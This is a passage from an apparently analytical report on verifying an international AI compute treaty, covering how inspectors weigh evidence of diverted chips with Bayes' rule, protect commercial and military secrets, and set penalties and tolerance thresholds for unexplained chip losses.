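Inspectors should therefore run both tests, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than accuse. At the 5 per cent limit, a flagged site has reported at least 42 failures. Examining 42 dead chips at ten minutes each takes about seven hours, so 60 alarms would occupy one inspector for about eleven weeks a year, plus travel. A site that can produce its dead chips can clear itself within a day. If hardware could not leave a flagged site for three days, the average site would lose about two days of shipments a year. The inspectorate should keep these alarms confidential, because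 otherwise an honest state would face new suspicion almost every month.

### Weighing other evidence

People easily misread a 5 per cent false-alarm rate as a 95 per cent chance that the state is cheating. The actual chance depends on how likely cheating was to begin with, and on what else investigators know. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the state is diverting ÷ chance if it is honest)

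Suppose inspectors initially believe that one in a hundred states like this one is diverting chips, which makes the odds of diversion 1 to 99. All the figures below are assumptions.

| Evidence | Chance if diverting | Chance if honest | Ratio | Probability of diversion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chips missing at one site | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9% |
| an undeclared building drawing 10 megawatts | 40% | 4% | 10 | 50% |
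| its owner bought cables made for AI clusters | 30% | 6% | 5 | 83% |
| a technician describes moving servers there | 20% | 1% | 20 | 99% |

If the shortage is the only evidence, the state is still about ten times as likely to be honest as not. Adding the power reading brings the case for diversion to the balance of probabilities. That reading has to come from the suspected covert site, because 40 missing chips would lower the declared site's power consumption by only about 0.4 per cent.

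Finding no other evidence is less informative than finding some. If investigators looked for an unexplained power load and found none, the probability of diversion would fall only from 9 to 6 per cent. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide such evidence, including putting the data centre inside a power plant and buying equipment through shell companies.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. An ordinary business that never needed to register might explain both the power load and the cables, in which case the third row adds little. A tip from a rival government also deserves a lower ratio than one from a technician with nothing to gain. IAEA inspectors have the same problem when they look for secret sites because, as Baker notes, they rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. A technician could also have something to gain. Wasil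 and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and a large reward would encourage both true and false reports.

The starting odds are the hardest part to agree on. If inspectors gave a state with a bad record a 10 per cent chance of diverting, the 40 missing chips alone would raise that to 53 per cent. Its allies would say that inspectors had condemned it for its reputation. The inspectorate could instead publish the likelihood ratios and let each government apply its own starting odds.

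### Commercial and military secrets

To follow up a shortage, inspectors have to enter rooms that the operator would rather keep closed. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to avoid undue interference and protect commercial secrets. Under its Additional Protocol, a state can also ask for managed access, such as limits on what inspectors may see, as long as they can still resolve their question. At a data centre, staff could cover neighbouring racks and move the server being checked to an empty room for testing.

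Military sites are harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. They describe a trade-off in which the openness needed to prove compliance makes a state feel less secure. If the 40 missing chips had gone to a lawful but secret military project, the government might rather remain under suspicion than reveal it.

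Nuclear agreements let a state withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, without revealing classified details. A similar exemption for chips would be dangerous, because the same H100 can analyse radar signals one day and train a forbidden model the next. It would be safer for the military to clear its chips' memory and bring them out to the inspectors, while keeping the building closed.

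### What an unexplained loss should cost

If the treaty sets each state a chip allowance (a million in the running example), it could automatically cut a state's allowance by the number of chips that state cannot account for. Alternatively, it could penalise a state only after someone has proved diversion.

An automatic cut in allowance needs no proof of intent and no vote, so a powerful suspect cannot block it. It takes effect while the investigation continues, and it gives operators a reason to keep good records. Critics can object that it punishes carelessness and bad luck. An honest state whose data centre burned down might be unable to prove its losses, just as Iraq could not prove it had destroyed its anthrax. A rival could also steal chips to shrink a competitor's allowance, and an operator who feared the cut might fake the remains of destroyed chips instead of admitting a loss.

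The size of the cut to a state's allowance also matters. If a state with a million chips diverts 10,000, admits that it cannot find them and loses 10,000 from its allowance, it still has a million chips, of which 10,000 are now secret. If only a quarter of the diverted chips show up as unexplained, the allowance must fall by four chips for each missing one just to keep the state's total at a million. At that rate, an honest state that lost 40 chips would give up 160, or 0.016 per cent of a million-chip fleet, which seems bearable.

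Even a penalty of four declared chips for each missing one would be a weak deterrent if the limit on training were low. About 920 hidden H100s can perform 10^25 operations in a year. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might give up 3,680 declared chips to keep them, and inspectors would still have to find the covert site.

Penalizing only proven diversion is fairer to the accused, and governments might accept heavier penalties under that rule. But proof will often depend on evidence that the suspected state controls, so the rule rewards the state for destroying it. Proof also takes time. The Board voted six years after Iran's breaches began in 2019, and a covert cluster could finish its work in months.

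An automatic cut in a state's allowance can work alongside a political body's judgment if the cut is a correction to the accounts and not a punishment. The state would get its allowance back when the missing chips were found, and a tribunal could settle disputes over how many were missing. The IAEA's model agreement sends most disputes to three arbitrators but excludes the Board's findings on diversion. A compute treaty could likewise reserve sanctions for a political body that had weighed all the evidence.

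### Tolerated losses

Inspectors cannot investigate every mistake in full. The IAEA does not ask states about mismatched cross-border shipments below about 0.002 significant quantities, which is 16 grams of plutonium. The same fraction of the chip detection goal is 20 chips. If a compute treaty ignored shortages of up to 20 chips at each site every month, the state in the example could divert 24,000 chips a year without being questioned.

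Inspectors can close a small case without an explanation, but the missing chips should still count toward the national total of unexplained losses and against the allowance. The inspectorate could also investigate a random tenth of small shortages as thoroughly as large ones. A state that took 10,000 chips in lots of 20 would create 500 shortages and face about 50 full investigations. Its shortages would also tend to fall just below the limit, whereas honest mistakes come in all sizes.
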